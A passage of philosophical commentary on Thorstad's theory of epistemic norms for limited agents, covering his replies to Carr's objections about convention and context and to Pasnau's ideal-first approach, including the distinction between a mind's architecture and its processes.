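Thorstad replies that Dogramaci's theory may well be conventional, but that a theory of limited agents need not be. Such a theory can accept the same limits and require people to think in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate or most coherent, or has the best consequences, and none of these requirements is a convention. He also sees reasons for people interested in limited agents to avoid convention. On Carr's reading, Dogramaci's rules make no allowance for individual ability, but someone who can think longer and harder than her neighbours may be required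 to do so. And people often can't tell which heuristic they are using without a laboratory study, so it would be hard for a society to praise or blame them for using it.

The reply shows that the link doesn't hold in general, but two of the three sources of convention don't depend on Dogramaci. If two small sets of rules are equally accurate for someone with a given memory, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. This seems harmless, because even if there is no fact about whether Nadia should view flats on Saturdays or Sundays, that wouldn't make her whole search arbitrary.

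Carr also objects that the norms depend on context. She lists some limits that seem to excuse a person, such as slow processing and limited storage, and others that don't, such as unreliable heuristics, delusional reasoning and an inflated opinion of one's own driving. She doubts that any principled distinction separates the two groups, and concludes that wherever theorists draw the line, "it could have been drawn elsewhere".

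Thorstad's answer comes from cognitive science, which distinguishes a mind's architecture from what goes on inside it. The architecture is whatever stays constant over time and across different tasks. It includes the limit on how many things someone can hold in mind at once, but not which things she is holding there now. Thorstad proposes treating the architecture as fixed and assessing everything else. This sorts Carr's lists well. Processing speed and storage are architecture. A bad heuristic isn't, because the same mind could have used a good one, and neither is an inflated opinion of one's driving, which results from how one has reasoned. A limited memory excuses people in general, but it doesn't automatically excuse a man who has forgotten his partner's birthday. Thorstad leaves implicit bias open because there is little agreement about what it is or whether it is irrational. He doesn't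 claim that the line is perfectly sharp, and notes that philosophers distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance without a sharp line.

The proposal is better than having no principle, and it helps separate a habit that someone could unlearn in a week from a fixed limit on her memory. One of his arguments for it, however, would also count some habits as fixed. He says that the architecture should be held fixed because nobody can change it at the moment of choice, but Magda can't change a ten-year-old habit during her minute either. If the relevant period is a minute, the habit excuses her, and if it is a year, it doesn't. Somebody has to choose the period, which is the kind of dependence on context that Carr complained about. The line is even harder to draw for an agent like Emmy, who can alter herself and may have no part that stays constant for long.

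Pasnau objects that a theory that doesn't begin from an ideal has little to go on except how people use words such as "knowledge". He would start from the best state humans could reach and ask how much of it we can reasonably expect in everyday life. For example, if even an ideally placed person couldn't prove that her senses are reliable without relying on them, we shouldn't demand such a proof before granting that ordinary people know things.

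Thorstad answers that a rule for directly judging ways of thinking, such as promoting accuracy, doesn't depend on ordinary usage, and that it has an advantage with Bayesian norms. Pasnau holds that the mathematics is too complex for ordinary people to follow those norms, so they can only describe an ideal. But many Bayesians think that people ought to reason in a Bayesian way and often do. Thorstad argues that their best hope is a theory that takes limits into account, in which people approximate the calculations, for instance by drawing a few samples from memory or updating only some of their beliefs.

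In his replies, Thorstad makes norms for limited agents independent of convention and usage mainly by accepting the other half of the dilemma. "Promote as much accuracy as possible" is an instruction to maximise, even if it covers only what a particular mind can do. Thorstad also describes his view as a form of satisficing, so he might prefer to require only that a person's methods be accurate enough, but he would then need to explain how accurate that is. A person's cognitive architecture doesn't determine the answer, because two people with identical minds could demand 60% and 75% accuracy of themselves, and both could meet their own demand.
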